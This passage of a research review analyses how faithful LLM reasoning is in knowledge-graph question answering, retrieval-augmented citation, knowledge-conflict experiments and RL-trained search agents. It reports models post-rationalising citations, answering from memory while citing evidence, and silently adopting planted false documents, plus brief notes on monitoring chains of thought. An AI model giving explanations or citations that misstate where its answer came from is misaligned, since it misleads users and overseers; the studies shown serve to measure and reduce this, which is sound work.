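Asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, the model without the restriction invented a daughter, Mabel Rose Ferguson, and gave her a mother, Alyssa Mastromonaco, who became the answer. With the restriction, only children recorded in the graph could follow the "children" relation. The model wrote this path and gave the correct answer:

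- Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali

Luo and colleagues count reasoning as faithful if its path exists in the graph, and they report a rate of 100% among correct answers. The algorithm guarantees this figure by restricting reasoning to paths in the graph, so it is not an experimental finding. Their result without the restriction is more informative, since only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ then had a path that existed.

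### What the graph adds to the scores

The table compares the percentage of correct answers for each method with that of the same answering model without the graph.

| Method and answering model | WebQSP (without / with graph) | CWQ (without / with graph) |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph, ChatGPT | 62.2 / 76.2 | 38.8 / 57.1 |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4 | 67.3 / 82.6 | 46.0 / 67.6 |
| Reasoning on Graphs, trained Llama 2 7B | 73.9 / 85.7 | 53.5 / 62.6 |
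| Graph-constrained Reasoning, ChatGPT | 59.3 / 92.6 | 34.7 / 72.7 |

Reasoning on Graphs offers the fairest comparison, because both versions of Llama 2 were trained on benchmark questions. Training without the graph raised the model's score on CWQ from 34.6 to 53.5, and the graph method added another 9.1 points. The comparison in the last row overstates the benefit of its method, since ChatGPT alone had neither the graph nor the help of a model trained on about 30,000 benchmark questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the second model, Graph-constrained Reasoning reached 75.8 on CWQ.

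Comparisons between rows are less reliable. Luo and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains at least one right answer. On the stricter F1 score, their method with ChatGPT beats Reasoning on Graphs by only 2.4 points on WebQSP and 4.7 on CWQ. Even baseline scores vary between papers. ChatGPT with self-consistency and no graph scores 61.1 on WebQSP in Sun and colleagues' results and 83.5 in Luo and colleagues'.

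F1 scores by number of hops show where the paths help most:

| Method | WebQSP, 1 hop | WebQSP, 2 hops | CWQ, 1 hop | CWQ, 2 hops | CWQ, 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs, no paths supplied | 50.3 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 23.3 |
| Reasoning on Graphs, every path's end taken as an answer | 57.1 | 25.5 | 17.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 |
| Reasoning on Graphs, full method | 77.0 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 37.8 |
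| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 75.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 43.8 |

On CWQ, the gain from supplying the paths fell from 31.8 points on one-hop questions to 24.5 on two-hop questions and 14.5 on longer ones, although *Reasoning on Graphs* states that the full method's advantage is especially clear on the longest questions. Sun and colleagues do report that their method's advantage over an ordinary chain of thought tends to grow with depth, but they measure depth by counting the relations in the official query, and the two papers may group questions differently.

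The last figure in the bottom row is puzzling, because the prefix tree holds paths of at most two hops. Some longer questions may have a shorter path to the answer from another entity in the question. Otherwise, no path the model wrote can reach a correct answer three hops away, so the model must have supplied the last step itself.

### Real paths that do not answer the question

A path can exist in the graph without being relevant to the question. If a program follows the plans in Reasoning on Graphs and returns whatever it finds at the end of each path, on average 46.9% of its answers are correct on WebQSP and 18.9% on CWQ. About four in five of its answers on CWQ are wrong, even though they all come from paths that exist in the graph.

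Luo and colleagues describe such a failure in their own method. Asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the model wrote a path from Bligh to a position she held, and then to that position's jurisdiction, Queensland. Every step is in Freebase, but the correct answer is South Brisbane. The reported rate of faithful reasoning covers only correct answers, so it excludes this case.

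Restricting a model to paths in the graph does little by itself to lead it to a relevant one. Luo and colleagues tried the prefix tree with a Llama 3.1 8B model that was not trained for the task, then passed its paths to ChatGPT. The combination scored 28.3 on WebQSP, less than half of ChatGPT's score alone. Evidently, paths that existed in the graph but were useless had misled ChatGPT, along with the tentative answers drawn from them.

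Even a path that ends at the right answer may not justify it. The Ferguson path shows that Hirsi Ali is the mother of one of his children, but not that she is his wife. Ferguson also has children with his former wife, Susan Douglas, so the same two relations could lead to Douglas. Luo and colleagues had a language model rate the logical coherence of their paths, and the average rating was 3.9 out of 5.

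The explanations written from the paths can be worse. *Reasoning on Graphs* presents an answer about Louisiana's time zone as an example of faithful and interpretable reasoning. The model explains that Louisiana is in Alexandria, that Alexandria is in the United States, and that the United States is in the Central Time Zone. But Alexandria is a city in Louisiana, and the United States spans several time zones. The answer, Central Time, is correct, but the model probably didn't get it from this argument.

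### Where the guarantee ends

All three designs return control to the model before the answer. Think-on-Graph does so when the model judges it has enough evidence or the search reaches its limit. Reasoning on Graphs does so once the program has retrieved the paths. Graph-constrained Reasoning does so at the end of each path, and then a second model that did not write the paths decides on the final answer.

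One example from *Reasoning on Graphs* shows what the model can add at this point. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's World Series in 1946, and the program retrieved two paths:

- 1946 World Series → champion → St. Louis Cardinals → stadium → Busch Stadium
- 1946 World Series → champion → St. Louis Cardinals → stadium → Roger Dean Stadium

The paths have identical relations, so they don't favour either stadium. The model chose Busch Stadium, the official answer, and cited the path that leads to it. It had probably learned that the Cardinals use Roger Dean Stadium for spring training. The data fully support its explanation, but the explanation omits this fact, which decided the answer. The paper labels ChatGPT's answer, Sportsman's Park, a hallucination, although the Cardinals did play there in 1946.

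The experiments with components removed give some idea of how much the final step relies on the paths. On WebQSP, Reasoning on Graphs had an F1 score of 35.2 with random paths from the graph and 49.7 with no paths, so what the model reads does affect its answers. The paper says that random paths do worse, but on CWQ the method scored 37.6 with random paths and 33.8 with none. The score with random paths was two thirds of the full method's, so either those paths often happened to include the answer or the model relied heavily on what it already knew.

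In Graph-constrained Reasoning, the second model does more than filter the tentative answers. Adding ChatGPT raised precision on WebQSP from 58.0% to 80.0%, which good filtering could explain. But it also raised recall, the share of the official answers found, from 70.1% to 76.9%. Filtering can't add correct answers, so ChatGPT must have found some elsewhere in the paths or in its memory.

Without the prefix tree, about half of the correct answers on CWQ came with a path that did not exist in the graph, yet accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy did fall on WebQSP. For many CWQ questions, then, the model could reach the right answer without a real path.

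Luo and colleagues give an example from WebQSP, a question about where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the restriction, the model wrote that he was born in Tampa but answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct. With it, the model wrote that he was born in Mobile and answered "Mobile". They describe this as making a hallucinated chain faithful. But the false chain was useful for judging process faithfulness, because it showed that the answer had come from somewhere else. The restriction corrects the birthplace but removes the only visible sign that the model may not have used the path.

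### Better searches in newer methods

Work from 2026 mostly improves the choice of path. In a hop-by-hop search, a branch can look useless near the start and prove essential later. *Foresight-over-Graph* (2026) addresses this by exploring further ahead and using what it finds to guide the earlier choices. It also keeps a small record of the graph so that the search can continue. The paper reports a 16.58% improvement on CWQ with fewer calls to the model.

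In *Bounded Path Context* (2026), a controller handles more of the process than in older designs. It determines which entities the search can reach, stores the paths and preserves the evidence. The model still chooses the relations and extracts the answer, as it does in the older designs.

A single path also cannot express a question with a condition. Answering the Nutbush question, for example, requires finding the composer's children who are also Ike's. A path method can retrieve each parent's children, but the answering model then has to compare the lists. Liu and colleagues instead follow the condition as a second chain in the graph, and they grade each answer by how much it draws on the graph or on the model's memory.

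The standard questions may also make planning too easy, because their wording often names the relations in the path. *HiddenPathQA* (2026) is a benchmark of questions whose wording doesn't reveal the path.

### Running the reasoning as a program

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) make the answer follow from the steps by having a solver compute it instead of the model. The model first translates the question into a chain that mixes plain-language sub-questions with code, in a language such as Python. The solver, a program that follows fixed rules, then runs the code to produce the answer. They tested the method on ten sets of questions from four subject areas.

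For the problem about Huhulians and their televisions, the chain could look like this:

1. What share of Huhulians own a TV? owners = 0.30
2. What share of those owners have at least four? four_or_more = 0.24
3. What share of all Huhulians have at least four? answer = owners × four_or_more

Python returns 0.072. If an experimenter changes 0.24 to 0.20, Python returns 0.06, even if the model had predicted a different answer. The answer always follows from the code, so this part of the process passes the intervention test by construction, which none of the three path methods can guarantee.

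*Logic-LM* (2023), which does the same for logic problems, describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful if the model has formulated the problem correctly. That condition concerns correctness rather than faithfulness, because the answer follows from the formulation even when the formulation is wrong, and a reader can find the mistake.

The guarantee does not cover the translation. A model can write a program to produce an answer it has already reached, and a planted hint could influence the program just as it influences an ordinary chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify every causally relevant factor and how those factors relate. The code meets this standard for the solver's part but does not explain why the model wrote it. A project page for *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* lists the interpretability of the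 translation as a remaining challenge.

For factual questions, the guarantee has the same limit as TrustUQA's queries. If the model writes a remembered fact into the program, the solver accepts it, and the answer is only as reliable as the model's memory.

Under strict execution, even a slight error in translation can ruin the result, and the formal version may lose information needed to solve the problem, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). One remedy it describes is a majority vote over several translations. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logical rules when the translation contains errors or does not yield a unique answer, and looks for the point where the chain breaks. This can recover an answer that strict execution would lose, but the answer then no longer follows strictly from the program the model first wrote.

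## Whether the answer depends on what was retrieved

A model given retrieved facts may still answer from memory unless a program computes the answer. Critics and supporters of retrieval disagree mainly about whether the model's answers depend on those facts.

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the retrieved evidence by changing or removing that evidence and asking the question again, as Wang and Liu did with their altered football tables. They can also test the answer's stated basis by checking whether the citations or the reasoning change when they should.

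### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define what a citation has to do to pass. RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program retrieves documents and puts them in the model's prompt. A citation that links a statement *s* to a document *d* is faithful if:

- *d* is one of the documents the model received,
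- *d* supports *s*, and
- *d* causally affected *s*.

The first two conditions amount to data support, and the third adds process faithfulness. A post-rationalised citation can meet the first two, as when a model answers from its training that the capital of Germany is Berlin and then cites a document that supports the answer. It fails the third, but a reader cannot tell this from the output alone.

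Wallat and colleagues therefore derive two testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or draw it from another source, such as another document or memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

They tested the second consequence on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations:

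1. The model answers a real user's question from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The new answer contained the same phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. Among these, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time (116 of 936) if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

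A bare phrase at the end of a passage supports nothing, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. Wallat and colleagues interpret them as post-rationalisation. They acknowledge assuming in their test that adding the phrase does not change where the model gets its answer. Checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

The experiment provides stronger evidence about citations than about memory. The document that originally supported the phrase was still in the prompt, so the model may have read the answer there and then added another citation by matching words. Such matching is more likely because Command R+ writes its answer without citations first, then writes a version with them. The 57% figure applies only to documents that the researchers had altered, so it is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. But if a few stray words in a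 document can lead the model to cite it that often, a citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

### Contradicting what the model remembers

Researchers had been studying the other consequence, that changing the evidence should change the answer, since 2021. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created knowledge conflicts, cases where the supplied evidence contradicts what a model learned in training. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer. One question was who the United States fought in the First World War. In the altered passage, the US declares war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany".

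They measured this with the memorisation ratio,

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. Answers that match neither do not count.

A T5 model trained on questions typed into Google gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Larger versions of the model had higher memorisation ratios, across sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Training on altered passages almost eliminated the problem, so it was partly learned.

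The habit makes sense given their training. Longpre and colleagues supplied one retrieved passage per question, and if that passage often lacks the answer, a model does better by ignoring it. Chen, Zhang and Choi found little memorisation when the retriever worked well and the model received more passages (*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, 2022). They tested the kind of reader that KD-CoT uses.

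Swapping names can also produce text that no careful reader would believe. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which seems sensible.

They therefore made the false evidence coherent. Each model first answered a question from memory and wrote out its background knowledge. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. The researchers kept only questions on which the model repeated its original answer when given its own background text as evidence. In the final test, the model chose between its original answer, the alternative and "uncertain". The table shows the memorisation ratio, as a percentage, on questions about entities in Wikidata.

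| Passages supplied | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against the remembered answer | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Two against, one for | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| One against, one for | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| Two against, two for | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| One against, two for | 86.2 | 91.0 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always gave up their remembered answer when all the evidence contradicted it. Xie and colleagues conclude from the cases with evidence on both sides that models have a strong confirmation bias. GPT-4 clearly showed this bias, since it kept its answer half the time even when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. The case is weaker for ChatGPT, which chose its remembered answer 43% of the time with one passage on each side and 63% with two. An impartial reader would choose it about half the time in both conditions.

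The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when that passage came second. An answer can therefore depend on aspects of the retrieved text, such as passage order, that have little to do with the facts.

These experiments also show that a document can affect an answer in one sense but not in another. Suppose a model knows that the US fought Germany and reads a passage that says so. Changing "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage would change the model's answer to "Taiwan", but removing the passage would leave the answer as "Germany". Replacing the evidence tests whether an error in the source could reach the answer, while removing it tests whether the model needed the source.

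### Replacing the triples

Canedo (2026) applied this kind of test to knowledge graphs in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 125 questions based on Wikidata. Each prompt contained 50 triples, including the ones on the path to the answer. Canedo then replaced all 50 with the triples for a different question. A strict prompt told the model to use only the supplied facts, and a permissive one let it add its own knowledge. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1.

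| Triples in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| For this question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |

Under the strict prompt, removing the evidence eliminated almost every correct answer. This drop partly measures how well the models follow the instruction. With no triples, they scored 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 when allowed to answer from memory, so the strict prompt suppressed correct answers they could otherwise have given. A model that follows the instruction could still recall an answer, find it among the triples and then give it. The strict prompt therefore makes the answer depend on the evidence being present, but doesn't ensure that the model gets the answer from it.

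The models' use of memory is easier to see under the permissive prompt. With the wrong triples, they scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they could not. The answers that were still correct had evidently come from memory.

Canedo also used four of the models to test which triples mattered. Keeping the path to the answer and replacing everything around it with triples from another question changed the score by only 0.003. The result was similar on questions that the models could not answer unaided. So when models need the graph, they need the path rather than the triples around it, which supports the basic idea behind path methods such as Think-on-Graph.

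Asking for evidence before the answer did not improve the answers. The triples the models cited matched the supplied ones slightly more often (by 0.028), but F1 fell by 0.021. Instructing the models to think step by step and follow one connection at a time also lowered scores on questions with two or more hops.

Canedo retracts an earlier finding that the graph made answers worse on questions with three or more hops. Only the prompt with the graph had prohibited using memory, so the comparison changed two things at once. When both prompts prohibited using memory, the graph helped on questions with up to three hops, and the result for four hops was inconclusive.

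It is also unclear whether wrong triples harm answers. The models scored 0.231 with wrong triples and 0.299 with none, but the prompts for the two conditions were worded differently. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with wrong triples than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with wrong triples.

Triples about an unrelated question mostly take evidence away and, unlike the passage about Taiwan, do not contradict the answer. For false triples, Canedo cites *RAG Safety* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which adversarial triples reduced the F1 of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%. The 70% matches that method's score on WebQSP. If the test used WebQSP, 38% is also well below the 49.7 the method scored with no paths, so the false triples would have displaced some correct answers that the model could have given from memory.

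This is the most direct evidence that a path method's answers depend on the triples it reads. However, an average doesn't identify which answers depended on them, and some of the remaining 38% may have come from memory. Canedo's results are also hard to apply to StructGPT or Think-on-Graph, because the models in Canedo's experiments received a fixed set of triples and could not choose what to fetch next.

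### Conditions checked from memory

Liu and colleagues record how each answer was reached instead of altering the graph. They argue that agents such as Think-on-Graph find candidate answers in the graph but leave the model to check the question's conditions from memory. One of their questions is which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. An agent can follow the graph from the award to its winners and then to their directors, who include Tom Hooper. If the model wrongly treats Hooper, who is British, as American, he stays on the list. Every triple on the path to him may be true, and the false claim about his nationality does not appear in the evidence.

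Liu and colleagues also object to how these agents discard entities. The graph lists 97 winners of the award, so a search that keeps three drops the other 94, along with every director who worked only with the dropped actors.

Their method, Compositional Chain-of-Relations, searches for relations and leaves the entities between them as unknowns in a query:

1. The program lists the relations that could extend the chain, and the model keeps the best three. It adds one relation at a time and can go back to another if the chain stops making sense. Here, this main chain runs from the award to its winners and then to the directors who worked with them.
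2. If the chain has reached the right kind of answer but a condition remains, the model restates the condition as a separate question, such as which of the directors are from America.
3. The model builds a second chain for the condition, from the directors through the relation for nationality to "America".
4. The program combines both chains in one SPARQL query, which returns only the directors who satisfy both.

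If the second chain fails, the model filters the candidates from memory. If the main chain fails, the model answers the whole question from memory.

To measure how often each route produces the answer, Liu and colleagues introduce the Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR). An answer gets a weight *w* of 1 if it comes entirely from running a query on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies partial results and the model decides the answer from them, and 0 if it comes from memory alone. Over *N* questions,

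KGR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ.

A second measure, Faithful-F1, is KGR × F1. The table shows results on CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini. Plan-on-Graph is an agent that plans its route and corrects it along the way.

| Method | F1 | KGR (%) | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no graph | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

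For the last row, Faithful-F1 is 0.691 × 57.8 = 39.9.

Think-on-Graph's KGR was only 30.3%, which means that between 39% and 70% of its answers came from memory alone, depending on how many received half marks. Sun and colleagues, who developed the method, had put the share at about 20%, but they counted only correct answers and used other models and question sets. Liu and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves, so an independent count would be useful.

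Checking conditions from memory seems to do less damage than the Hooper example suggests. When Liu and colleagues removed the second chain and let the model filter the candidates, KGR fell from 69.1% to 49.8%, but F1 fell only from 57.8 to 52.0. Many of the answers that lost their support in the graph were evidently still right.

KGR records which route produced an answer, but this record is not a causal test. If a query produces the answer, a false nationality in the graph would change the result. If someone deleted the nationality triples, however, the method would fall back on the model's memory and might return the same directors. The record would at least show the switch, as Wallat and colleagues' first test requires. As with StructGPT, though, it cannot show why the model chose a relation. The weight of 0.5 is also a convention, since nobody measured how much the graph contributed to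 the answers given that weight.

Another problem with Faithful-F1 is that it multiplies two averages. Suppose a system answers one question correctly from memory and another incorrectly from the graph. Its F1 is 50 and its KGR is 50%, so its Faithful-F1 is 25, even though its only correct answer came from memory. Multiplying the two scores for each question before averaging would give zero.

An answer can also get a perfect score for grounding because the graph is missing a fact. One CWQ question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph answered "University of Washington", which was marked wrong. The new method found eight of Robinson's teams, filtered them by fight song, and returned the official answer, Washington Huskies football. But Robinson, who is best known as a basketball player, also played basketball for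 the university, and its teams share the song. The query probably excluded the basketball team only because Freebase does not link the song to it.

### Whether the reasoning changes with the answer

Even if an answer depends on the evidence, the written reasoning may not show it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared the chains of thought that a model wrote for opposite answers to the same question. The study used 200 questions, half about famous entities and half about obscure ones, each paired with a document that gave a false answer. It tested eight models, some of which were the same model with thinking switched on and off.

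The comparison covers the obscure questions under two prompts. In one, the user presented the document as a source that disagreed with the answer the model had already given. The other told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

Jeripity Venkata measured the similarity between embeddings of the chains. The average was 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.784, or 96% as high, for pairs with opposite answers. Chains for unrelated questions had a similarity of only 0.140.

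In one pair, the document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this once and rejected it once, but both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer who discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and taught guitar. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain of thought shows what the model knows about the subject, whatever the model decides, and recommends that people who monitor models pay attention to expressed confidence instead. On the obscure questions, lower confidence predicted that a model would follow the document, but the correlation between confidence and whether the model had known the fact beforehand was only 0.134.

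The 96% figure probably makes the chains seem less informative than they were. Two texts about the same person will be similar whatever they conclude, and a single "not" can reverse a text's meaning with little effect on its embedding. Before comparing the chains, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which show what the answer is based on. Even in the Seki pair, a reader of both chains could tell from the deciding sentences why the answers differed. In one, the model suggests that there may be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, and in the other, it objects that the claim does not fit what it knows.

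The sample is also small, with 3 to 13 pairs per model. GPT-4o was the only model whose chains clearly changed with its answers. In the pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, one chain contained specific facts and the other contained a statement that the model did not know. The study is correlational, because Jeripity Venkata did not alter any chains to see whether the answers would change, and the instructions changed along with the answers.

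For models that produce separate thinking text, that text changed more with the answer than the visible reasoning did (similarity of 0.709 versus 0.787), mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits Young's finding that models mention a planted hint more often in their thinking than in their replies.

A more direct approach is to check whether the model mentions the conflict at all. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They selected 86 advanced exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then gave the models a plausible document that supported a wrong answer and asked them to choose an answer and briefly justify it. They ran the same test on two older sets of conflicting documents.

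The models adopted the document's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, where the false claims are more blatant. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would read, while Claude mentioned it more often in the justification.

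The models most often failed by adopting the false answer without mentioning any conflict. The answer probably depended on the document in these cases, since the models usually got the question right without it. A citation to the document could therefore be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, but the user would not learn that the model normally gives a different answer.

Luo, Rath and colleagues also embedded the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the documents they rated least plausible but only about a quarter of those they rated most plausible, whose errors users would find hardest to spot.

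## Whether search agents trained by reinforcement learning reason from what they find

A search agent finds its own documents, whereas researchers chose what the model read in the experiments with false documents. ReAct's developers taught the loop with six handwritten examples in the prompt, but since 2025 search agents have often learned to search through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the program scores only the final answer, training does not directly favour reasoning that uses the retrieved text.

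### Learning to search from right and wrong answers

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. An attempt runs as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning in a marked block, called a thought below.
2. If it lacks some knowledge, it writes a search query in a second kind of block. The program runs the search and inserts three passages.
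3. The model is supposed to reason again after each set of passages. It can then search again or write its answer.
4. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The attempt ends with an answer or when the model has used up its allowance of actions.

The reward *r* is 1 if the answer exactly matches the official one and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

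E[*r*] − *β* *D*,

where E[*r*] is the average reward, *D* measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference version, and *β* sets how much that counts. Only the words that the model wrote itself contribute to the training signal. When Jin and colleagues also counted the words of the retrieved passages, average accuracy fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 over seven question sets. An untrained model of the same size scored 0.304 with a single search at the start and 0.239 with IRCoT. A model given the same kind of training without a search engine scored 0.276, so access to Wikipedia clearly helped. On TriviaQA, however, the model without search scored 0.539, compared with 0.638 for the search agent. The agent may therefore have been able to answer many of the questions without searching, and it earned the same reward whether an answer came from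 the retrieved text or from its own parameters.

### The same training on a knowledge graph

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KG-R1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to search Freebase. It can call four functions, each covering one hop. Two list the relations that lead out of or into an entity, and two follow a chosen relation forwards or backwards. For the Nutbush City Limits question, the agent could list the song's relations, follow "composer" to Tina Turner and then look up her children. It has up to five turns and, unlike StructGPT, chooses the order of the calls.

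KG-R1 also rewards more than a correct answer. In each turn, the agent earns rewards for following the required format and for making a query that returns valid data. At the end, it earns one reward for a correct answer and another if a correct answer appeared anywhere in the data it retrieved. The table shows the effect of this last reward, in percentages of questions.

| Version | WebQSP: answered correctly | WebQSP: answer retrieved | CWQ: answered correctly | CWQ: answer retrieved |
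|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-R1 | 82.8 | 77.5 | 65.3 | 52.1 |
| Without the retrieval reward | 78.7 | 65.4 | 62.6 | 45.0 |

KG-R1 answered more questions correctly than it retrieved answers for. The gap on CWQ was 13.2 points, so at least a fifth of its correct answers were not among the entities it retrieved. Some of these cases may be matching errors, but KG-R1 could plausibly have answered others from memory, since a larger Qwen model with no graph answered 16.6% of CWQ questions correctly.

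The retrieval reward narrowed this gap. Without it, the agent gave a correct answer that it had not retrieved on at least 13.4% of WebQSP questions, compared with 5.2% with the reward. Most of this change would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

There is also good evidence that KG-R1 uses the graph. After training on WebQSP, the agent used Wikidata instead of Freebase without retraining. It answered 83.4% of the questions in T-REx, a set based on Wikidata, compared with 22.8% for the larger Qwen model without a graph, so most of the agent's correct answers must have come from the new graph.

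### Three comparisons of text

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, looked at the steps between the question and the answer. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, call their framework VERITAS. It has three measures, each comparing two neighbouring pieces of an agent's output:

- **Think-search:** does the query follow from the thought before it? A model trained to judge whether one text implies another gives one score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a second, more lenient in principle, by judging whether the query is a reasonable response to the thought.
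- **Information-think:** does the next thought use the retrieved text? Claude answers yes or no, and marks down thoughts that ignore the passages, contradict them or add claims they do not support.
- **Think-answer:** does the answer follow from the last thought? The main score checks whether the answer's wording appears in that thought. Zhou and colleagues also tried the implication model, but found that it often rejected short answers that did follow.

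They applied these measures to published agents, including DeSA and *ReSearch* (2025), which also learned to search without example reasoning to imitate. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and the second is for HotpotQA. Claude scored the queries and the use of the text.

| Agent (7 billion parameters) | Correct answer | Query follows from thought | Thought uses retrieved text | Answer appears in last thought |
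|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.480 / 0.433 | 0.935 / 0.817 | 0.685 / 0.564 | 0.808 / 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.488 / 0.436 | 0.906 / 0.827 | 0.241 / 0.236 | 0.032 / 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 0.396 / 0.406 | 0.869 / 0.808 | 0.707 / 0.586 | 0.877 / 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.468 / 0.424 | 0.627 / 0.256 | 0.255 / 0.160 | 0.575 / 0.485 |

Search-R1 was weakest at using the text it retrieved. More than four in ten of its thoughts on HotpotQA failed this test. DeSA's query score on HotpotQA was 0.256, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that every agent scored well on queries.

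Accuracy was a poor predictor of the other scores. ReSearch had the lowest accuracy of the four agents on both datasets but the best scores for using the text. The most accurate agent on Natural Questions scored 0.488, but its thoughts contained its answer only 3.2% of the time.

### An answer that the last thought leaves out

That agent is a version of Search-R1 with an added reward for keeping to the output format, which Zhou and colleagues took from *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025). They read some of its output to find out what had gone wrong. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the agent received passages and then wrote only that it needed to find out who won the prize. It often kept searching like this until it reached the limit on turns and had to answer, so its last thought before answering was a plan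 for another search.

This pattern probably explains most of the 3.2%, although Zhou and colleagues did not count how many attempts ended that way. The measure covers only the last thought, so an agent that reads a name in a passage and answers without repeating it there fails it. The score may be higher on HotpotQA simply because some of its questions ask which of two named things came first, so a thought that restates the question includes the answer.

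A low score therefore doesn't mean that the agent ignored what it found. The model trained without a search engine scored 0.297 on Natural Questions, well below the format-rewarded agent's 0.488, so many of that agent's answers must have depended on the passages. In terms of Jia and colleagues' diagram, the information went directly from the prompt, which by then included the passages, to the answer. The thoughts don't show which passage mattered, but the answers may be as well grounded as those of the original Search-R1.

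### Rewarding the links between steps

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to add the three measures to the reward:

*R* = *w*₁*R*(answer) + *w*₂*R*(information-think) + *w*₃*R*(think-search) + *w*₄*R*(think-answer).

They set *w*₁ to 1, *w*₂ to 0.05 and *w*₄ to 0.02. They set *w*₃ to zero because Search-R1 already wrote sensible queries, so only two of the transitions earn a reward.

Asking Claude about every thought would have made training too slow and expensive. The researchers therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and trained a smaller Qwen model on 24,000 of them to give the same judgments. The Qwen model agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

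The table shows averages over the seven question sets.

| What training rewarded | Correct answer | Thought uses retrieved text | Answer appears in last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Answer and information-think | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Answer and think-answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| Answer and both | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

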